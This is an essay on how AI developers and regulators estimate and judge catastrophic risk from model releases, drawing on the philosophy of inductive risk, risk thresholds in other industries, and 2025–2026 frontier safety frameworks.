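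The Indian government's chief economic adviser, writing in Mint, distinguished models that are already public from future ones. He thinks banning existing open models would punish honest users without stopping anyone dangerous, because no law can recall a file that people have copied all over the world. For most harms he prefers better defences to bans. He makes an exception for biology, because nobody can patch a virus once it is spreading, and wants international limits on models that could help make one.

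He considers the objection that it must be too late for biology as well, and answers that every capable model, large or small, lowers the barrier a little further. The first half of his position is right about marginal risk, but this answer goes too far. Once K3 is public, another open model adds to the danger only if it helps attackers in a way that K3 and the others don't, such as being better at biology or running on cheaper computers. A developer could publish a weaker model without lowering the barrier at all. His answer works much better for models that are more capable than anything already downloadable, which are the releases he most wants to slow down.

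The existence of K3 does not justify releasing such a model. The developer would have to argue that someone else will soon publish an equally capable one, and in the summer of 2026 that was far from certain. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for more open-source AI the day after K3 appeared, but The Wire China noted that he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech, and suggested that China might now need to limit open-weight releases. An American developer that published its weights because it assumed China would do the same could be wrong, and it could not take the weights back.

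Publishing a model's weights also changes the baseline for judging later releases. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. If each developer compares its model only with those already public, all ten can stay under a limit of 0.2 points while together raising the risk by one point. A developer or regulator will notice this only if they also compare each release with a fixed starting point, such as the models that were public on a particular date.

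## Whether value judgements can be kept out of risk estimates

Estimating the risk of a release requires many choices. Freitas-Groff had to choose which past events resemble the arrival of AGI, and Righetti how many science graduates would attempt an attack. If values influence such choices, the empirical premises of a release argument already contain value judgements. A developer that combines a forecast with its own values may also be using the forecaster's values.

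Elliott and Richards report in *An Introduction to Values and Science* that philosophers now widely reject the ideal of value-free science, although some still defend it. The best-known argument against the ideal is based on inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Both sides agree that values influence what scientists study and what society does with the results, but they disagree about the role of values in working out what the evidence shows.

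### The case for keeping them apart

The best-known official attempt to keep value judgements out of risk estimates is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which advised US agencies that regulate hazards such as cancer-causing chemicals. Under its scheme, scientists first assess a risk by asking whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose and how much of the substance reaches people. They combine the answers into an estimate. Officials then manage the risk by deciding what to do about it in view of the costs, the law and the public's wishes.

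The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) says the report's first recommendation was to keep this distinction clear. The report also recommended that agencies publish a written assessment before making a decision and have outside scientists review the assessment. This makes it harder for an official who has already decided to permit a chemical to order a low risk estimate to support that decision.

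Dressel's *Inductive risk* gives two reasons for wanting to keep value judgements out of risk estimates. The first is autonomy. If scientists' values shape an estimate, they narrow the options of everyone who relies on it, including people who never agreed to those values. The second is to avoid wishful thinking, since wanting a chemical to be harmless is no evidence that it is. Both reasons apply to AI. A developer's hope of releasing a model should not lower the estimate of its risk, and a government that relies on a safety institute's forecast should not unknowingly adopt the institute's politics.

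The 1983 committee knew that the evidence would often be too incomplete to settle every step of an assessment. It identified dozens of points where scientists must choose between plausible assumptions, such as how to extrapolate from rats to people, and it wanted agencies to write guidelines for these choices in advance.

In 1996 the council revised its advice in another report, *Understanding Risk*. It still distinguished analysing a risk from deciding what to do about it, but it no longer wanted scientists to finish the analysis before anyone else joined in. It recommended that officials and the people affected help decide which harms the analysts study and which assumptions they use, and keep discussing these choices as results come in. For example, if residents near a factory are worried about asthma, even an excellent estimate of cancer deaths would not answer their question.

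The 1996 report thus gave values a larger role in framing the questions. Four decades earlier, the philosopher Richard Rudner had made the bolder claim that scientists also need values to answer the questions.

### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by rejecting some weaker arguments for his own conclusion. Scientists have biases, but a defender of value-free science can reply that good scientists try to suppress them. Scientists also choose their topics, but they do that before the research starts. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would need values. His argument, written out, is roughly this:

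1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.
6. Therefore making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

In Rudner's example, one scientist tests whether a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison, and another tests whether a batch of belt buckles is sound. The first scientist needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake could kill someone. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked that question.

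Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. Someone might try to avoid premise 4 by always using the same standard of evidence, as many researchers do when they call a result "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, adds that scientists can always abandon a convention when the stakes are high enough, so keeping to it implies a judgement that they aren't that high. Where the law fixes the standard, a scientist may have no such choice, but then the institution that wrote the rule has made the judgement.

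### A cut-off for dangerous models

Premise 4 is easiest to see in a test with a pass mark. Suppose that one AI model in ten is dangerous, and that dangerous models tend to score higher on a developer's test. The developer must choose the score at which it flags a model. Cut-off A misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Cut-off B is a lower score, so it misses only 5% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, A would miss 20 dangerous models and wrongly flag 45 harmless ones, while B would miss 5 and wrongly flag 270.

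| Cut-off | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 |
| B | 5 | 270 |

Moving from cut-off A to cut-off B catches 15 more dangerous models and adds 225 false alarms, or 15 false alarms for each extra catch. B is therefore better only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Two evaluators can agree on every number in the table and still choose different cut-offs. One will then report that a model has no dangerous capabilities while the other flags it.

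The choice also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, then out of 10,000 models B still catches 15 more of the 100 dangerous ones than A does, but it also raises 2,475 more false alarms. B is then better only if a miss is more than 165 times as bad as a false alarm. So an evaluator who prefers A may care a lot about false alarms, or may believe that dangerous models are rare. Two evaluators can easily disagree about how rare they are, because there is no good estimate of the base rate.

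### Reporting a probability instead

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected premise 1. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If a scientist declares the batch safe, the doctor may take too great a risk. If the scientist applies the doctor's standard and rejects the batch, the vet wastes good vaccine. A single probability is useful to both, because each can weigh it against how bad a mistake would be in their own case.

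The same solution works for the AI test. The evaluator can drop the cut-offs and report how often models with similar scores turn out to be dangerous.

| Score | Models out of 1,000 | Dangerous models | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below B | 635 | 5 | 0.8% |
| Between B and A | 240 | 15 | 6.25% |
| Above A | 125 | 80 | 64% |

If a miss is exactly 15 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 1/(15 + 1), or 6.25%, the figure in the middle row. A developer that thinks a miss is worse than that will hold back a model with a middling score, and one that thinks it is less bad will release it. The evaluator doesn't need to know either developer's view. One developer could also use the same 6.25% for two decisions, offering the model as a service that it can switch off while refusing to publish the weights.

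Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 6.25% has accepted a hypothesis that could also be wrong, and so must again decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities.

Jeffrey has the stronger argument, at least where a probability means a degree of belief. A person can be 6.25% confident of something without first accepting a statement about their own confidence. Uncertainty about the probability isn't a separate problem either. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, points out that it reduces to a single probability, the average of the possible figures weighted by how likely each is. A scientist can separately report how far new evidence might move that figure, which is also useful to know.

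But Jeffrey admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a probability, would be very hard to put into practice, and doesn't resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, print Maxwell's equations without giving their probability. According to Winsberg, people often misread Jeffrey as claiming that scientists who report probabilities are free of values.

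Scientists who advise governments also have to put their results in a form that officials can use. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for these scientists, partly by generalising his assumption about the form their results must take. Suppose an agency asks whether the risk from an AI model is "low" (under 5%) or "high", and the evidence supports anything from 2% to 8%. The adviser has to pick one answer, and it is hard to see how to do that without considering which mistake would be worse. The agency could avoid this by accepting a range as an answer.

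### Choices made before there is a number

Jeffrey's solution assumes that someone already has the evidence and only needs to report what it supports. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists take inductive risks long before that stage. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she illustrates this with research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer.

In 1978 toxicologists at the chemical company Dow published a study of liver tumours in rats fed dioxin for two years. Regulators relied on the study, so other pathologists later re-examined the slides of the rats' livers, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and once at the request of the paper industry in 1990. The three examinations produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify some of the slides, so they voted and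 called agreement among at least four of them a consensus. The new count led Maine to relax its limits on dioxin.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who calls every borderline growth cancer. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help, because the same habit would then affect treated and untreated rats alike. It could not work fully here because rats on the higher doses had visible liver damage, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats. The pathologists could therefore foresee which way their habit would bias the result, and Douglas argues that they had to consider whether leaving the public unprotected would be worse than burdening industry with needless rules.

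The choice of dose model mattered even more. Some toxicologists assume that any poison is harmless below a certain dose. Others assume that a smaller dose of a cancer-causing chemical lowers the risk of cancer but never removes it, as with radiation. It was unclear from the rat study which assumption was right. Rats given the lowest dose had no more tumours than untreated rats, but there were only 50 of them, so a tumour that dioxin caused in 1% of rats would probably not have appeared at all (0.99⁵⁰ is about 61%). Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits for dioxin about 100 times higher than countries that didn't, such as the United States.

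People who test AI models make similar choices. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions about making a pathogen. Forty answers are clearly dangerous, and another 30 are half right. The model's score is 20% if the evaluator counts the half-right answers as failures and 35% if the evaluator counts them as successes. Evaluators also decide how many hours to spend trying to get better answers from the model, and whether to discard a run in which the software crashed. A developer who sees only the final score can't correct for these choices.

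Machine learning doesn't remove the need for value judgements. Justin Biddle argues this in *On Predicting Recidivism* (2020), about systems that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The designers have to decide what counts as reoffending and which records to train the system on. If they use arrests, the system learns partly whom the police tend to arrest. They must also trade off the risk of keeping a harmless person in jail against the risk of freeing someone who goes on to hurt somebody. The judge may see only a score, which looks like a measurement. The same concern applies when a developer uses one AI model to grade another's answers.

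Douglas argues that scientists can use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence. She limits her argument to research in which a mistake has foreseeable effects outside science. It usually doesn't apply to physicists who study beams of atoms, or to anyone whose result is practically certain.

Her argument also assumes that scientists have the same moral duty as everyone else to consider the foreseeable results of their mistakes, and that the public tends to act on what scientists say. Someone could accept this and still think scientists should fulfil that duty by passing the uncertainty on to whoever makes the decision. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, replies that scientists can pass on a few such choices, but that an inquiry contains too many, and they are too complex, to pass on them all. He adds that scientists who hedge every statement may end up telling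 decision-makers nothing useful, and that how much to hedge is itself a question of values.

### How neutral an estimate can be

MacGillivray offers the most practical defence of neutrality. He accepts that values determine which risks a society studies and how it responds. He argues only that people who weigh evidence, choose models and estimate quantities should aim to get the facts right, and leave weighing the consequences of error to a later, explicit decision analysis.

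He thinks Rudner and Douglas were misled by thinking of regulation as sorting chemicals into safe and unsafe. An old American law, the Delaney Clause, did work that way, banning any food additive found to cause cancer. The rule became unworkable once chemists could detect tiny traces of many such substances. Regulators now mostly want to know how large a risk is and what each possible response would achieve.

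An assessor often can't know what the consequences of a mistake would be. A town at risk of flooding could build a levee, move its residents or improve its evacuation plans, and overestimating the risk would be far more expensive with some of these responses than with others. MacGillivray also complains that Douglas and others tend to treat overregulation as a cost to industry alone, when it can use up public money that would have saved lives elsewhere.

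A further danger is that the assessor and the developer each allow for the seriousness of a mistake without knowing that the other has done so. In the hospital example, suppose the best estimate of the chance of an attack is 0.5%, but a cautious assessor reports 1%. A developer that counts each caused injury three times, and so has a break-even probability of about 0.8%, then withholds the model, although it should have released it given its own values and the best estimate.

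MacGillivray's answer to Douglas's rat example is that assessors can run both dose models, count borderline tumours both ways and report all the results instead of choosing one. The AI evaluator can likewise report that the score is 20% or 35%, depending on how one marks the half-right answers. Elliott and Richards object that scientists must still decide which range of possibilities to describe. The number of results can also become very large, since ten choices with two options each give 1,024 versions of the estimate.

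The objection is correct, but separating predictions from value judgements still keeps most of its benefit. A developer can use an estimate that value judgements have influenced, as long as it knows whether any of the assessor's choices would move the estimated risk across the break-even probability, and if so, which ones.

MacGillivray concedes that a full analysis of this kind is expensive, and that sometimes nobody understands a problem well enough to calculate the best policy. Calculating one anyway, he writes, would be "an act of faith rather than of science". In such cases he suggests precautionary rules, or policies that do reasonably well across many possible outcomes. Many of the questions people have about catastrophic risks from AI are this poorly understood.

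Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, wants to minimise but not eliminate the influence of outside values on which claims scientists accept. He asks scientists to state their uncertainties clearly and to distinguish claims they accept as knowledge from claims that people merely use as a basis for action. He builds partly on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who allows outside values to raise the amount of evidence a claim needs but never to lower it. On this view, the seriousness of a mistake might justify demanding unusually strong evidence before accepting that a model is harmless. A government in a hurry could still act on weaker evidence, but it could not call the claim established.

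Winsberg is much more pessimistic about separating predictions from value judgements. If you ask an expert whether you can cross the road before a truck arrives, the expert has to estimate the truck's speed and also weigh your life against your wish to get across to answer yes or no. The expert may not know how much of the answer came from each. Many proposals for managing values assume that scientists could write down their values for others, or that the public could give its values to scientists. Winsberg thinks this is impossible in practice, because a useful list would need to include exactly how much each outcome matters compared with every other.

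His main example is a model of what would happen if South Africa set a minimum price for alcohol. The researchers estimated that a minimum of 10 rand per drink would prevent 20,585 deaths over 20 years. They divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. With ten groups, they could also have estimated whether the policy would hurt the poorest tenth of the population. Someone who cares a great deal about the very poor would want ten groups. Someone who cares mostly about saving lives might prefer five, so that the effect on the poor doesn't distract from the deaths prevented. This was one of a great many choices in the model, and the researchers may have made it without any of this in mind.

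Winsberg shows that nobody could list all the value judgements in a complex estimate. But he goes too far when he says that learning which technical choices an expert made hardly helps a layperson. In his example, a truck is approaching, and an expert tells a pedestrian that it is safe to cross but that another brand of speed detector would have given the opposite answer. That gives the pedestrian an excellent reason to let the truck go by. Winsberg also accepts that it helps to know roughly what an adviser values, since you can ignore someone whose values are very different from yours.

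He tentatively suggests that scientists make the important choices together with the people who will bear the consequences, much as the council recommended in 1996. He worries that the scientists, who would have to explain the options, might not be able to do so neutrally. The details of dangerous-capability tests may also be too dangerous to share.

### Shown dangerous, shown safe or not ruled out

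Even with a neutral estimate, somebody has to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. One rule would let a developer release a model unless someone shows it is dangerous, while another would require the developer to withhold it until someone shows it is safe.

The test with two cut-offs shows how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose that "shown dangerous" means a probability of danger above 50%, and "shown safe" means a probability below 1%. Models that score above A are then shown dangerous, models that score below B are shown safe, and the 240 models in between are neither. If critics have the burden of proof, developers release all 240, and 15 of them are dangerous. If developers have the burden of proof, they withhold all 240, and 225 of them are harmless. People who agree on these figures can still disagree about who should have the burden of proof.

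People who discuss test results often treat a failure to find a risk as evidence that there is none. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not show that LLMs help novices make viruses, but it was too small to rule this out. The headline "no significant effect" is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the models are safe.

The burden of proof also affects who has a reason to look for evidence. A developer that can release any model nobody has shown to be dangerous gains little by testing thoroughly. If it has to show that the model is safe, it has a strong reason to pay for tests, but also a reason to choose tests that the model will pass.

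AI companies often use a third phrase, that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. Taken literally, this is true of every model, even one that scores below B, since five of the 635 models that do so are dangerous. The phrase is informative only if the speaker has some level of confidence in mind. Given the same evidence of a 0.8% chance, one company could say it had ruled the capability out and another could say it could not.

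In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, including tighter security for the weights and filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to need these safeguards. It said it was acting as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for previous models.

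In Stamenkovic's terms, Anthropic took the possibility that Opus 4 could seriously help someone making such a weapon as a basis for action, without accepting as knowledge that it could. The empirical premise was that the test results were compatible with that capability. The value premise was that wrongly leaving the safeguards off would be much worse than wrongly putting them on. Many people might die after a miss, whereas a false alarm would cost the company some money and annoy biologists whose harmless questions the filters blocked.

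That comparison justifies the safeguards much more easily than it would justify withholding the model. Because Anthropic released Opus 4, users kept nearly all of its benefits even if the alarm was false. If the company had refused to release any model whose dangers it could not rule out, each false alarm would have deprived users of all those benefits. The same evidence can therefore be strong enough for one precaution and too weak for another, just as the same probability could be high enough for Jeffrey's vet but not for his doctor.

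As AI models improve, a danger can become harder to rule out even when nobody has found it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report published with the model in February 2026, covers whether the model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer help to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could become able to fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

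The staff were making a prediction, and they knew the work, but they were employed by the company that wanted to release the model. Someone also had to decide how many of them would have to say yes before the company could no longer rule out the danger. If one of the 16 had said yes, a company that feared missing a real danger might have treated that as enough, while one that feared a false alarm might have waited for a majority, as the pathologists did with their slides.

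## What level of risk is acceptable, and who may decide

Even if everyone agreed on the size of a risk, someone would still have to decide whether it was small enough to accept. American aviation rules require that a failure that prevents an aircraft's continued safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk that a plant kills a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Such figures are risk thresholds, limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. When Koessler and colleagues collected these examples in 2024, AI companies did not seem to have clear risk thresholds.

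### Where other industries draw the line

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Perhaps for that reason, many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million per year. They agree much less about large accidents. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

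A limit is also hard to interpret unless it states what it applies to. At one failure per billion flight-hours, an airliner that flies 4,000 hours a year has a 1 in 250,000 chance of disaster each year, while a fleet that flies 100 million hours has about a 1 in 10 chance. A limit for AI could apply to each release, each company or the whole industry, and the same number would be far stricter for the industry than for a single release.

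Some limits on the probability of an accident fall faster than the death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each time the toll rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold, so the permitted number of expected deaths falls tenfold. Someone who only wanted to minimise expected deaths would have no reason to lower the limit this steeply. The rule rests on a value judgement that one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each.

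A developer that adopted an acceptable-risk figure from another industry would also adopt the value judgements behind it. Airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from the trip, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. The maritime industry took more care when it borrowed from aviation. It calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

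### Criteria other than a fixed limit

Many industries use two risk thresholds, and operators must make any risk that falls between them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The principle comes from a British law of 1974.

Suppose a new filter at a chemical plant would prevent one expected death and cost £10 million, and the government values preventing a death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the filter. Under ALARP, the operator would have to install it unless a cost five times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. Critics complain that the principle is vague, makes people too cautious and stifles innovation. The vagueness comes from the word "grossly", and deciding which ratios it covers is a value judgement.

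Other criteria require the operator to use the best available technology or to get the consent of the people affected. The choice of criterion can change the decision. Suppose a model would add a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills hundreds of people, and six more months of work on its safeguards would halve that risk. Under a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the developer can release the model today. Under ALARP, the developer must do the extra work first, unless losing six months of benefits is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A rule requiring the best available technology allows release today if nobody has better safeguards. Under a consent rule, release must wait until the people at risk agree.

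The four criteria lead to different decisions on the same facts because they are based on different ethical views. Koessler and colleagues associate risk thresholds mainly with utility, since thresholds concern outcomes and general welfare. ALARP adds a duty of effort, so a developer must keep reducing even a small risk if it reasonably can. The best-technology rule requires only effort, and would allow a very dangerous product if nobody knew how to make it safer. Requiring consent protects a person's right to refuse, even when the refusal makes people worse off on average. A regulator can also build fairness into a threshold, as the United States does by setting stricter limits for oil and gas sites near schools, hospitals and prisons.

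### Compute, capability and risk

AI policies use two other kinds of threshold that are easier to apply. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A government worried about road deaths could regulate the size of a car's engine, its top speed or the chance that it kills someone. The government cares about the chance of a death, but engine size is much easier to measure.

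Developers know before training starts how much compute they will use, but compute is a poor guide to danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. In their opening statement to *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer inspection.

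Capabilities are a better guide to risk, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society can defend itself. A capability that is tolerable in a hosted model with good monitoring could be intolerable in a model whose weights anyone can download.

### The case for stating a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds. First, these thresholds limit harm to society directly, rather than through a proxy that may be wrong. Second, they let a company treat different dangers consistently, because it can measure both cyberattacks and pandemics in expected deaths, whereas two capability thresholds might tolerate very different amounts of harm without anyone noticing. Third, they require the company to act on its risk estimates. Fourth, they prevent it from deciding after the tests that whatever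 risk it found is acceptable. Fifth, they leave the company free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a detailed regulation might lock in current ones.

The main objection is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Another is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has more uses than its maker can foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law has long had to decide which consequences a person is responsible for, and that a regulator can do the same for AI, for example by counting terrorist attacks but not job losses. A third objection is that people will never agree on how much a life is worth. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make this judgement implicitly whenever they release a model.

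They also concede that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. This weakens their argument about motivated reasoning, because a company held to a fixed limit can still adjust its estimate. As one remedy, they suggest having separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that nobody can manipulate the overall estimate. But the steps are not independent, and assessors who each see only one step may not account for this. A regulator that checked the whole estimate could guard against both problems, although it would need a lot of expertise.

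Anyone who sets a threshold has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Larger benefits justify a looser threshold, but developers and regulators should consider them when setting it, not when a promising model has just exceeded it. One way to be cautious is to add a safety margin, which Koessler and colleagues think should be wider for grave and irreversible harms.

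A risk limit also depends on which hazards it covers and over what period. American rocket launches used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the previous total of 90. For AI, a limit on harm within 12 months would fit easily with yearly planning, but it would leave out an attack by a terrorist who took three years to make a weapon with the model's help.

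They advise companies to state a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds. While risk estimates remain poor, the risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, exceeding it could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

### The two numbers behind a capability threshold

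A capability threshold that a company sets without this work still implies an estimate of the risk and a judgement about how much is acceptable. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful" help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Novices are people with a basic relevant technical background. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model without more safeguards. The passage on accepting risk doesn't give a number for those levels.

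Righetti's model of bioterrorism, in which AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 0.16% to 1.1%, can supply one possible set of numbers. Suppose that Tier 2 describes the AI in his model and that OpenAI's safeguards would stop nine out of ten of the extra attacks. The reasoning behind the threshold would then be:

1. Without extra safeguards, Tier 2 models add about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic.
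2. With the safeguards, they add about 0.09 points.
3. An added risk of 0.9 points is unacceptable, and an added risk of 0.09 points is acceptable.
4. Therefore OpenAI may deploy a Tier 2 model only with the safeguards.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and premise 3 is a value premise. The acceptable level must be between 0.09 and 0.9 points. If a model that just misses Tier 2 can be released without these safeguards, the level is probably near the top of that range, since such a model would be almost as dangerous as one that reaches Tier 2.

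OpenAI has not endorsed these figures, Righetti's estimate is for AI in general and not for one company's model, and the nine-in-ten figure is only an illustration. But the exercise shows how large a risk the word "acceptable" could cover. Even 0.09 points is 900 times the loosest yearly limit in the survey of other industries, and that limit was for accidents with 1,000 deaths, whereas Righetti's epidemics kill at least 10,000. Someone who found this shocking could conclude that Righetti's estimate is too high or that the safeguards must work much better than nine times in ten, which are both empirical claims, or that OpenAI accepts too much risk, which is a value judgement.

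Comparing every model with the tools available in 2021 guards against small increases in risk adding up. But the test doesn't measure how much risk a particular release adds, because by 2026 a novice could get help from many other models.

### What developers have to state in 2026

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition, developers that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They must also define tiers of risk, based at least partly on capability, and explain why using these tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. They must apply the tiers with a safety margin, because tests may miss some of a model's abilities, the model may improve after testing, and people may get around its safeguards. They may proceed only if they judge the risk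 acceptable, and they must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification that includes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The code sets no acceptable level of risk. Each company chooses its own criteria, and its risk estimate can be as imprecise as "moderate" or "probability: unlikely". A company could comply without ever stating what probability of disaster it would refuse to accept. The code requires companies to give reasons, which outsiders can criticise, but the reasons need not be comparable.

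OpenAI's framework meets this demand with tiers, margins and a written justification for each deployment. According to the framework, the company has applied a margin by treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. The framework does quantify severity, covering the risk that a model contributes to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

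That is a much lower threshold than the company chose for itself a year earlier. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That version also dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks. Much of that category returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", in the document OpenAI wrote to meet new laws in California and the EU. The main change in between was that lawmakers had gained influence over the list, and there is little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown.

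Anthropic has moved away from promising a fixed level of safety for its own models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's earlier policies as requiring safeguards at each capability level that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The version that replaced them in February 2026 separates the safeguards Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs at each capability level from what the company itself plans to do. Readers can therefore compare what Anthropic thinks would be safe with what it expects to manage alone. The company also publishes reports assessing the catastrophic risks from its systems.

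In an April 2026 survey of unsolved problems, Ziosi and colleagues find several gaps in current practice. Capability thresholds show that a harm is possible but often don't account for how likely it is. Some developers stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add more safeguards. Developers also often leave out the safety margin. Capability tests reveal little about harms such as discrimination.

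There is no agreed way to add up risks. If a model has a tolerable risk of helping hackers and a tolerable risk of helping terrorists, the two together may not be tolerable. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should stop a release, or whether a company could make up for it by reducing another. Some engineers allow such exchanges, under the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. People who think that each potential victim has a claim to protection will object, even if the total risk does not increase.

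Some researchers hope that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, will justify these decisions better. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies and that safety cases cannot rule out unknown dangers. A safety case also needs a definition of "safe enough", which requires someone to set an acceptable level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the regulator sets that level, not the manufacturers.

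### Developers or regulators

The case for letting developers decide is that they know their models best and can act quickly. They have the test results, see how customers use the model, and can change a safeguard the same day. A regulator that took months to approve each update might delay security fixes as well as dangerous capabilities.

Someone's knowledge of a model is a reason to trust their estimate of its risk, but it doesn't give them special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. A surgeon knows the death rate of an operation better than the patient does, but the patient still decides whether to have it. Developers also lack some of the relevant facts. Koessler and colleagues note that governments hold the intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in society's defences. A company also has a reason to set the limit on acceptable risk too high, because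 it receives much of the income from a release while other people bear much of the risk.

Internal checks can improve a company's risk estimates. Since April 2026, an independent trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A reviewer could find that a risk the company estimated at 1% is actually 2%. But one company would still be deciding for everyone that a 1% risk is low enough.

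Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. Regulators answer to an elected government, don't profit from the release, and can hold every company to the same limit. In the EU, they also have some power to enforce their decisions. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission could demand access to models or order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall is less useful when a model's weights can be downloaded, so a regulator would need to act before the weights are released.

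One objection to letting regulators decide is that they lack the expertise. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Another objection is that companies may influence the rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed its own framework for US federal regulation in June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Regulators may also be too cautious, because voters are more likely to notice a disaster than a cure that never arrived.

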